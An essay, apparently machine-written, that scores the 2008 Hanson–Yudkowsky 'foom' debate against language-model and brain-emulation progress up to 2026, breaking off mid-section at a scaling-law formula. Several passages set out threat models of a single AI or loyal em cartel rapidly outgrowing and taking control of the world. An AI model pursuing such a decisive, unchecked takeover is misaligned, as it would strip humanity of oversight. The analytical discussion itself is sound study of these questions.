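# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on the intelligence explosion, scored against the age of language models

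## The debate of 2008 and how its claims can be scored

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, was a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both men thought that machines would probably match human thinking within a century, and that few events in history would matter as much. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, run by one small project, might improve itself so quickly that it outclassed the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson instead expected growth to speed up enormously across a whole economy of competing and trading parties, none of which would get far ahead of the others.

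Since about 2020, most AI research has turned to language models, a kind of system neither man described in 2008. Enough time has passed to settle many of the smaller questions they argued over while debating the main one, but people who follow AI still dispute who did better.

### The exchange and its texts

In 2008 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy, had spent nine years as a computer researcher, and was best known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Yudkowsky, twenty years younger, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He hoped to build a self-improving AI whose goals stayed good for people. The two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. They first clashed there in June 2008,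 and the main exchange ran from 12 November to the middle of December.

Most of the texts are in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free ebook of about 730 pages from MIRI. Besides the posts, it contains a selection of the two men's comments, the transcript of a 2011 live debate, two later posts by Hanson, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky.

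Hanson opened with a fable about venture capital. A company called UberTool plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep going in private until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s as part of a similar plan. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation, on page 10 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook, was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should fare better than UberTool.

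Carl Shulman, one of two guests who joined the debate, argued that even Hanson's favoured scenario, in which software copies of human brains come before other AI, could end with one winner. He reasoned that once a project could run a copy of its own engineer for less than an engineer's wage, hardware would replace expert staff as the limit on its research, and a government could give it much of the nation's server capacity. Hanson called this a basic economic confusion, because although selling copies makes a firm rich, anyone else with money can also pay for research into better copies. The other guest, the economist James Miller, predicted that governments would foresee cheap copies years ahead and spend trillions on crash programmes, with the American and Chinese militaries each taking risks that both would prefer to avoid. Hanson replied that there need be no race to win.

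Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion, according to Hanson (page 493 of his ebook with Yudkowsky), was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience were for it and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 were for it and 33 against. Both sides had lost supporters to the undecided, but Yudkowsky had lost more. Hanson claimed the win but said it probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such events.

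### Two pictures of the same future

Hanson's list of their points of agreement is longer than the heated argument would suggest. Both thought that people could reach machine intelligence either by writing it directly or by copying brains, and that somebody should be working on how to make it safe. Hanson wrote on page 26 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky did not dispute the second figure in his printed reply, but it was Hanson's estimate and had no upper limit.

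Yudkowsky called the sudden leap "foom" and defined it on page 235. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI, where "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades. These would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He added that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

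Yudkowsky acknowledged that the basic idea was older. The mathematician I. J. Good had pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, which could do the same again. Yudkowsky supported this idea with a reading of history. Natural selection designed brains, but better brains did little to change how natural selection works. Human brains then produced science and industry while staying much the same themselves. In each case, what made the improvements was separate from what it improved. An AI that can rewrite its own program removes that separation, because every gain also makes it better at finding the next one. He thought an AI below some threshold would stall, while one above it would improve extremely fast. He expected the decisive advantage to come from a few deep insights into architecture, meaning the general design of a mind, so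 a small team could plausibly build such an AI first.

Hanson argued that to go from unimportance to taking over the world, an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. He thought this absurd. Yudkowsky replied that this was not his claim. He imagined some number of years of ordinary development up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology, and more after it. In his closing statement of 11 December (page 403 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook), he added that a foom lasting two years would still be enough for his argument. Hanson remarked that this might give the world a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. After that concession, speed matters less than it first seems to, and the argument depends mostly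 on whether one project could pull away from all the rest.

Hanson reasoned from economic history. His essay of June 2008 for an engineering magazine, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, forecast a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with machine intelligence as its likely cause. Over the very long run, he argued, growth has kept to a steady rate except when it jumped to a much faster one. The last three jumps came with humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If another jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up between 60 and 250 times. The world economy, which doubles in about 15 years, would then double in a week to a month, according to the passage that Econlib (2008) quoted from the essay. (Dividing 15 years by those two factors actually gives about three months and three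 weeks, so Hanson's round figure runs ahead of his own multipliers.)

That is also an explosion by any ordinary standard, but it differs from foom in who gains. Hanson called this question of locality the "real sticking point" (p. 355). He told the Jane Street audience that the first humans displaced their rivals almost entirely, because the two had few ways to share what made humans special. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through neighbours copying them and interbreeding. Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe a lead, but they needed a large economy around them and others could imitate what they did. The gains spread more evenly with each of the three transitions, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. He expected AI developers to sell to customers, keep to common standards and pick up each other's advances, so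 that the whole sector might grow very fast with no single project far in front.

They agreed more on general principles than this suggests. Early in the exchange, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. For example, a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaks and shared standards narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added several factors, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its abilities. He said he gave recursivity most of his attention. They disagreed about how large that factor would be compared with all the others.

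Each also distrusted the other's way of reasoning, with some cause. Hanson was extrapolating from only three jumps in growth. The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), reviewing the ebook in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found the growth argument unconvincing because the data set was so small and so little explained why the pattern should continue. Hanson himself called the three events a useful but weak guide in 2013. Yudkowsky objected that past growth had come from human brains running at human speed, so the trend was weak evidence about a world with different brains in it. But he said his own method gave only loose, qualitative conclusions, and Hanson objected that it relied on untested concepts Yudkowsky had made up for the purpose. Häggström described the contrast as induction against deduction, leaned towards Yudkowsky through most of the book, and ended by saying that he did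 not know who was right.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that learns from text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers choose the architecture, or the arrangement of the calculations, and since the late 2010s nearly all of them have chosen some version of the transformer. Developers do not write the knowledge in by hand. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

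The model is trained by prediction. It receives a stretch of text from a book, a web page or a piece of computer code, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (or, more precisely, every token, which may be only part of a word). An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the model writes fluently. It has also learned a great deal about the world, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well requires knowing some chemistry.

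In a second stage, developers make the model useful by training it to imitate good answers, to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly, and to solve problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. If they also give it software for running code, searching files and acting on what it finds, the model can carry out long tasks as an agent.

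Training a large model takes far more computing power, or compute, than producing one answer with it. A company pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as its machines can handle. The model's parameters are stored in a very large file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep it secret, although rivals can still train their own models on the answers the secret model gives.

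The terms of the 2008 debate fit language models awkwardly. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether architecture or content mattered more. Hanson used "content" to mean a system's small modular features and "architecture" to mean its most important and least modular ones (Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook, p. 355). A language model's architecture fits into a short program, and nearly everything the model can do lies in its parameters, where facts and skills are mixed together and not at all modular. Readers who count the parameters as content will tend to think the record favours Hanson, while those more struck by how much a single simple design can learn will tend to favour Yudkowsky.

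### Scoring a debate without forecasts

Neither man left a list of dated predictions with probabilities attached. Yudkowsky wrote on page 18 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions. It is still possible to take something that has since happened and ask which of the two views made it less surprising. The rule for this comes from Bayes's theorem:

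odds after the outcome = odds before it × (probability of the outcome on Hanson's view ÷ its probability on Yudkowsky's view)

Suppose an outcome had probability 0.6 on Hanson's view and 0.2 on Yudkowsky's. If it happens, the odds in favour of Hanson's view triple. Someone who started at even odds now gives Hanson's view a probability of 75 per cent. Someone who started at 4 to 1 for Yudkowsky still favours him, at 4 to 3. A single result like this should not settle much, since it had a one-in-five chance of happening even on Yudkowsky's view.

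Hanson used the same measure in 2008. Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the series of growth jumps failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, and said that it would be "only one or two bits of surprise". One bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin toss correctly, and two bits is the surprise of calling two in a row.

The most common mistake in this arithmetic is to count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose a second claim follows from the first. Once the first has come true, the second has a probability of 1 on either view, so it doesn't change the odds. Someone who multiplies by 3 again gets odds of 9 to 1 and reports 90 per cent confidence when the evidence supports 75. Usually the two claims are less closely linked. If the first outcome raises the probability of the second to 0.9 on one view and 0.75 on the other, the second multiplies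 the odds by 1.2, bringing them to 3.6 to 1.

The same calculation shows that settling the main question in Hanson's favour would add little support for his view. Hanson's figures for the chance of a sudden overpowering AI were 1 per cent for his own view and 10 per cent for Yudkowsky's. If powerful machine intelligence arrives without such an event, that outcome had probability 0.99 on Hanson's view and 0.90 on Yudkowsky's, so the odds move towards Hanson by a factor of only 1.1. If Yudkowsky had meant 50 per cent, the factor would be about 2. A sudden overpowering AI, by contrast, would shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 10. Evidence for Hanson therefore has to come mostly from smaller claims on which the two views differed more, about where progress would come from and what developers would share.

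On those claims a scorer has to estimate the probabilities from what each man wrote, and the texts do not support exact ratios. Four verdicts are about as fine a scale as they allow: a claim favours Hanson, favours Yudkowsky, is split because some parts or fair readings of it favour Hanson and others favour Yudkowsky, or is undecided because the evidence is not yet available.

The date of a statement also matters. The ebook collects statements from 2008, 2011 and 2013, and both men have kept discussing the subject since. A statement from 2008 deserves more credit for foresight than the same statement from 2013, when neural networks had already begun to win image recognition contests. A recollection from the 2020s is not a forecast. Opponents' summaries also depart from the original claims. In 2013 Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that might take over the world in a short time,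 "e.g., a weekend", more than four years after Yudkowsky had said that two years would be fast enough.

Some predictions depend on conditions that have not yet arisen. Yudkowsky said that an AI would take off once it passed a certain point in its own development. A year in which no AI takes off refutes this only if some AI has passed that point. On page 403 he set an upper bound on the point, a mind slightly beyond the human level that could write its own textbooks of AI theory, though the point itself would probably come considerably earlier. An AI that clearly reached the bound and did not take off would be evidence against his prediction. Hanson's doubling time of a week to a month applies to the next growth mode, which he expected within a century or so, and the economy of 2026 has not entered it. Neither prediction has clearly failed, but a forecast that only such late events can contradict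 deserves little credit in the meantime. Each man's score therefore has to rest on his other claims, which the evidence so far could more easily contradict.

### Who has claimed the win

In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger applied much the same test to the whole ebook. To avoid choosing flattering or embarrassing quotations, the blogger used only that document and compared the two men with each other instead of with an ideal forecaster. The blogger considered only claims on which the 15 years since the debate had brought strong evidence, worded each so that Yudkowsky affirmed it and Hanson denied it, and then asked whose followers would have been more surprised.

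The blogger judged five claims to have fairly clear outcomes, three for Hanson and two for Yudkowsky. The outcomes of several others depended on how generously one read the text. The blogger concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but allowed that other weightings could give anything from a draw to a comfortable win for him. Hanson's lead is smaller than three to two suggests, because two of his points are about sharing between AI systems, one about learned knowledge and the other about better algorithms, and the blogger noted that they mirror each other. If they count as one point, the clear claims are tied at two each, and Hanson leads only because the blogger considered one of Yudkowsky's points minor.

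The blogger was sharpest about how painful it had been to find clear predictions in 700 pages, and advised ignoring anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. The blogger did credit Hanson for preferring concepts that had already proved useful for prediction to new ones.

One reader objected that most of the questions should wait, because both men were talking about the run-up to an intelligence explosion and nobody could yet say how that would look. This objection is right about the central dispute but less persuasive about the rest, since some of the claims concerned how ordinary AI research would go, and there is now plenty of that to examine. Other readers accepted the method but reversed the results, giving Yudkowsky a point that the blogger had thought was clearly Hanson's, or vice versa. A later reviewer was the harshest, concluding that if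 intelligent people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after the time for it has passed, the predictor may only have been skilled, like an astrologer, at writing sentences that will look right afterwards.

That objection is fair against both men, and it limits how much confidence any verdict on them deserves. Judging their views is still useful, because even a view too vague to score like a weather forecast can leave its holder unprepared for what happened.

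Yudkowsky thinks he won the debate. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he said that history had matched his side better than Hanson's. His main example was AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. He said that, judging by what they had written beforehand, people of Hanson's outlook had been surprised by these programs, even if they could find a smooth trend in hindsight. A critic replied that this was not a forecasting record, because the events could be read in too many ways and Yudkowsky had given no probabilities to score. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that this standard would throw out most of what we know about anyone's judgement, and that people tended to apply it only to records they disliked. The defender has a point, but the timing of Yudkowsky's claim weakens it more than the missing probabilities do. He relied on programs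 that play board games and made the claim a year before the release of ChatGPT, when most of the evidence from language models was still to come.

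## Would brain emulations arrive before other AI?

A whole-brain emulation is a program that copies the workings of a brain. In Hanson's version, researchers would scan one person's brain closely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of every cell on a computer. A good enough copy would think and talk like the person. Hanson called such a program a "bot" in November 2008, and in the comments he and Yudkowsky settled on "em".

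Hanson thought brain emulations would probably arrive before AI that people had programmed directly, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. Hanson called this a modest disagreement (Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook, p. 26). He took at face value both the trend projections that put emulation two to six decades away, between 2028 and 2068, and the view of most veteran AI researchers that success by programming was many decades off. Yudkowsky gave no dates in his reply to Hanson's post, though Hanson understood him to expect hand-coded AI within the next few decades. Both men expected some kind of machine intelligence within a century. These ranges were so wide that either technology could have arrived first without contradicting much else they believed.

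### How Hanson expected the race to go

Hanson set out his scenario for emulations in a post of 22 November, "Emulations Go Foom" (pages 88 to 92), starting with who would invest in them. He argued that an emulation that costs more to run than any human wage has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore gain from spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1 per cent chance of success. Hanson thought nobody would fund such a project, because the investors would capture only a small part of the gain and no group with a trillion dollars to spend would believe the pitch. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 per cent chance cost less than a billion dollars.

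In Hanson's scenario, most brain emulation projects would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate ten years of losses. The survivors would aim for fidelity first, at whatever running cost they could afford, until one of them had an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson doubted that this project could be much more than a year ahead of the next. He could not think of many ways to emulate a brain, so rivals would not have to start from scratch, and news of a success would attract enormous investment.

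The leader would then try to make its em cheaper by simplifying the software, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected the first several orders of magnitude in savings to come easily and further savings to be much harder. He thought a few key insights would help a lot, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could make a program a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and that anyone able to do that to ems could also make them smarter. Hanson answered that the first em would probably copy far more detail than it needed. That makes the early savings plausible without a deep theory of the mind, though it doesn't help with the later ones.

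Developers would start selling ems once an em cost much less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Selling might leak secrets, but Hanson thought developers would find the revenue irresistible. Regulators would still need months or years to approve ems, and customers would need time to reorganise their work around them. The first team to build a good em might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to cut costs far enough to earn the largest revenues.

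Owners would put their fastest ems to work on the most valuable projects, including better ems and computer chips, and the world economy would settle into much faster growth. The leading firm might earn trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson could not see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over the world, unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

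### Copies of a few loyal people

Shulman argued in the comments that ems would make powerful cartels easy to form. A project could scan a few clever people who shared an ideology and knew the relevant science, then run millions of copies that all started with the same aims. A government could scan only people whose loyalty it trusted, test some copies to destruction, regularly restore the others from earlier saved states, and check how each change affected their motives. Shulman thought such a state would be safe from revolt at home and that its ems, running thousands or millions of times faster than people, could extend its control over the rest of the planet.

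Hanson replied that projects seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, few of whom would be "pathologically loyal". Twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so he doubted that early ems would cooperate well enough to sustain a strong cartel. He admitted that an economically powerful Stalin might manage it. Shulman thought the profit motive was a large assumption. Cheap ems would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance, so he doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology in private hands. The copies would also have a reason to cooperate, since they would know the kind of competition that would follow if they did not.

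Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that ems were no more likely to produce a single winner than most other technologies that undercut competitors on price. Shulman answered that he was not calling peace impossible, but thought that keeping it during this kind of arms race would need either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives. He preferred treaties. Yudkowsky remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and said anyone who thought a particular foom would be different had to explain why.

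Hanson's printed replies don't address the saved states, Shulman's best point. Twins and ideologues quarrel after years of separate experience, but copies that a project restored every week would have little time to grow apart. However, each restored copy would forget whatever it had learned since the save. The cartel would work well only if its managers could keep the copies' new skills while discarding changes in motive, and nobody in 2008 knew how hard that would be with a brain.

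Their dispute over whether the first firm with cheap ems could pull ahead in research centered on what those ems would cost it (pages 112 to 116). Yudkowsky said that the leader would get its research staff wholesale while everyone else paid retail, and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that a firm that keeps an em for its own research gives up the rent the em could have earned, so the work costs as much as if the firm had hired from outside. James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that at first only the leader would know how to make cost-effective ems, so its money would buy far more research than anyone else's. Selling the technology would end that monopoly, but the leader could keep the design and pay for research by selling what its ems produced, such as music and computer games, with little risk that anyone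 would steal the software. Hanson's point about lost rent would then matter less, because rivals could not rent the ems for their own research at any price.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that an emulation must produce the same outputs as the original brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Building an emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both.

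Wiring maps are the most advanced part of brain emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues added the brain and nerve cord of the male fruit fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. This map, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, is the largest finished so far, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. In *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the MRC LMB, a partner laboratory in Cambridge, put the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years.

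The next animal is a vertebrate, the zebrafish. For Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, three institutions recorded a young zebrafish's neural activity as it behaved and then mapped its brain, but human proofreaders have not finished correcting the map. Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders had completed only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

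A wiring map leaves out much of what a working model needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers could estimate the missing values from recordings of neural activity, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm, the most anyone has recorded is about half the neurons, for a few minutes.

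Models built on the maps can still reproduce some behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of a female fly. They gave every neuron the same settings and made each connection's strength proportional to its number of synapses. When they sent sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during this test, and that the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

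Andregg (2026), the head of the start-up Eon Systems, claimed much more in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, saying in March that the company had connected Shiu's type of model to a simulated body and reached "91% behavior accuracy". Carboncopies, a brain-emulation foundation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success. Two weeks after the announcement, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted an experimental rebuttal, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. Since no worm brain evolved to move six legs, lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a model works the way the animal does. Mineault found the same problem in the fly demonstrations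 that spread online in September, after the release of the male map. In one, a fly seemed to play a video game, but the demonstration's creator said that the system had been overtrained on a single music track and did not generalise to others.

At the other extreme of scale, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, in 2024. They used 14,000 graphics processors, and the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed. The wiring was largely guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan of one team member's brain that was far too coarse to show single cells. Each simulated neuron also had only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

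A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. Since the 1980s the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 to about $100 in small animals, but at that price mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price must fall to one cent per neuron for a billion dollars to cover a human map. Software is already replacing much of the proofreading, and a newer method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out single connections. If proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, Schons expects the first human map to cost about a hundred billion dollars with today's equipment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a more optimistic figure of about $4 billion. The memo's author prepared many of its estimates with an AI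 model, and the $4 billion figure depends on a combination of fast microscopes and tissue preparation that nobody has yet built.

Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, but it could come 20 to 50 years later, and the estimate depends on first emulating a fly or fish. The first human emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without anyone's memories. Hanson's ems, which were copies of skilled workers ready to do their jobs, would take longer.

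Hanson expected dozens of groups to join the race to emulate a human brain once a 1 per cent chance of success cost a billion dollars. That race has not begun. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Funding is small enough that losing two American grants worth a little over $4 million set back mouse brain mapping, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*.

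### The verdict on order of arrival

This claim favours Yudkowsky. Companies already sell language models for skilled work such as programming, while the most advanced brain models reproduce fragments of a fly's behaviour. Even if the contest stays open until an AI can do everything a person can, ems could win only if AI stalled for decades while brain science sped up. The LessWrong memo argues that even if AI reached the general human level tomorrow and took over the research, a human em would probably take about a year or more, because chemical preparation, scanning and animal tests cannot all happen at once.

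Language models are not ems if an em must reproduce the state of a particular brain, though Hanson's defenders might call them a kind of copy of human minds because they learn from human writing. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a close parallel, a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Language models are also not quite what Yudkowsky predicted, since their developers write a short program and leave the rest to training.

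The verdict deserves little weight. Neither man stated a figure, but Hanson called the disagreement modest. If he gave other AI a 40 per cent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 70 per cent, the outcome multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 1.75, which would move someone who started at even odds to 64 per cent. That is less than one bit of evidence, and it concerns a side question, because other AI arriving first does not imply a local takeoff.

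Hanson's forecast for emulation still looks reasonable. The late 2040s fall near the middle of his range, which as of 2026 has not yet begun. He was wrong about other AI, where he relied on the pessimism of veteran AI researchers. This counts modestly against his habit of accepting expert opinion at face value on questions where the experts had little evidence.

### What carries over to language models

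Hanson said in the comments that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and language models have made that assumption false. Some of the scenario's details don't fit language models either. An emulation would have human motives and a claim to human rights, and an emulated lawyer would already know the whole of a lawyer's job. A language model may do some of a programmer's tasks for less than the programmer's wage and be useless at others, so its cost has to be compared with wages task by task.

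Most of the economic story needs only a mind that is expensive to make once and cheap to copy. Training a language model takes the place of developing the first em, and running the trained model takes the place of running a copy. With that substitution, Hanson's post yields several predictions that the record of language models can test:

- Many groups enter once private investors can afford an attempt, although most will fail and imitators may earn more than the pioneers.
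- After the first clear success money pours in, and the leader stays no more than about a year ahead.
- The cost of running a mind of given ability falls by several orders of magnitude early on, mostly through many small savings, and then falls more slowly.
- Developers sell their minds once these undercut wages, even at the risk of leaking their methods. Shulman expected a leader to keep the technology to itself for a time, or a government to seize it.
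- Customers need months or years to reorganise their work around the new minds.
- Developers put copies to work on the next version. Hanson and Shulman both expected this, but only Shulman thought it could carry the leader out of reach.

Hanson's prediction that no project would get far ahead of its rivals faces a harder test with language models than with brain emulations. He expected emulation projects to stay close partly because there were few ways to emulate a brain. AI developers aren't all copying the same thing, so if they still stay close, leaks and imitation must be stronger than his scenario required.

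Shulman's argument about cartels is stronger for language models than for brain emulations. Hanson's reply depended on human nature, citing twins who fight and believers who fall out. A developer can start every copy of a language model from the same file and return it to that state after each task, as Shulman proposed doing with ems. The copies would not have separate lives in which to grow apart, though they might still work badly together or share an aim that their developer never intended.

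## Big insights, small improvements and general-purpose systems

Whether one AI project can pull far ahead of its rivals depends partly on how large individual improvements are. A project that alone finds one of a few very large improvements may leave everyone else behind, but finding ten small improvements out of ten thousand won't give it that kind of lead. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large insights bring most of the gain. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a blog post of March 2018, he wrote that unusual lumpiness was the main reason he understood for expecting an intelligence explosion inside a single project.

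### Ten insights or thousands

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve (page 142 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook). He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers. They eventually have a special rule for almost every sum they meet, and no reason to evolve general addition. A person who understands addition needs none of those rules. In December 2008 he wrote that intelligence was mostly about architecture, and architecture was mostly about deep insights (p. 406). His standard example was the Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached, which lets a program infer likely causes from effects.

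At the Jane Street debate in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality (p. 445). Five pages later he said "one or two", but by then the question was how many insights would let one project outgrow the rest of the world. His reasons came from biology. He thought the human genome, which is small and by his estimate at least nine-tenths junk, could not contain a thousand deep principles of thought. He also argued that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people and that five million years is too short a time for evolution to build much new machinery, yet no chimpanzee does science.

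Hanson agreed that something important had happened to early humans, but asked how many more such changes there were to find. He thought that insights followed something like a power law, with many of narrow use and a few of wide use (p. 144). He also warned that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and said that anyone relying on powerful insights should ask how often they come and how many the job would take (p. 351). The blogger 1a3orn quotes this warning in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the debate in 2023.

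A power law does not settle the argument, because a distribution with a few giants in it might itself count as lumpy, as the wiki note *Lumpiness* points out. In the simplest version, the largest fraction p of all insights brings this share of the total gain:

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

Here α is a number above 1, and the higher it is, the rarer very large insights are. The top 1 per cent of insights bring 10 per cent of the gain if α is 2, and 53 per cent if it is 1.16. Hanson's view requires a value nearer 2. He never gave one, but in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the biggest jumps in a technology such as the locomotive made up only a small part of its total improvement.

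Evidence from older software gives him some support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year, though the data were noisy and took a lot of judgement to interpret.

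### Engelbart's head start

Hanson's main historical example was Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team broke up in the 1970s. Engelbart published his plan in 1962. In 1968 he demonstrated linked documents, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Some of these technologies took decades to reach ordinary offices.

If a few key ideas were enough to win, Engelbart's team should have pulled far ahead. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that travelling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much (p. 10). Engelbart already had most of the key ideas but lacked the thousands of small ones.

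Yudkowsky's explanation was that the loop was too weak (pp. 15–16). A mouse speeds up editing but doesn't change the brain that has the ideas, whereas an AI that improved its own ability to learn would change the source of the ideas. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that foresight about a product does not by itself produce a lead, but it is little evidence about machines that redesign themselves. Until very recently, though, people did nearly all the work of building language models, so the models' history is a fair test of what Hanson said about details.

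### What went into language models

Before 2017, most language programs used a type of neural network called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps updating a running summary. Early words tend to fade from the summary. Training is also slow because the network must finish processing each word before it starts the next, which leaves much of a modern chip idle.

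Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate. For each word, the network calculates the relevance of the other words available to it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. This operation, called attention, takes the place of a running summary. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention can link "it" directly to "trophy". During training the network does this for all the words at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel.

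Whether even the transformer counts as one insight depends on how you count. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and the transformer's inventors borrowed several existing tricks for training deep networks. Their own contribution was to discover that attention worked well without the recurrent network. At Jane Street, Hanson said that AI veterans tended to see new architectures as old concepts repackaged (p. 473), and the transformer fits that description even though it changed the field.

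Scaling laws came next. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as they spend more compute on training it:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

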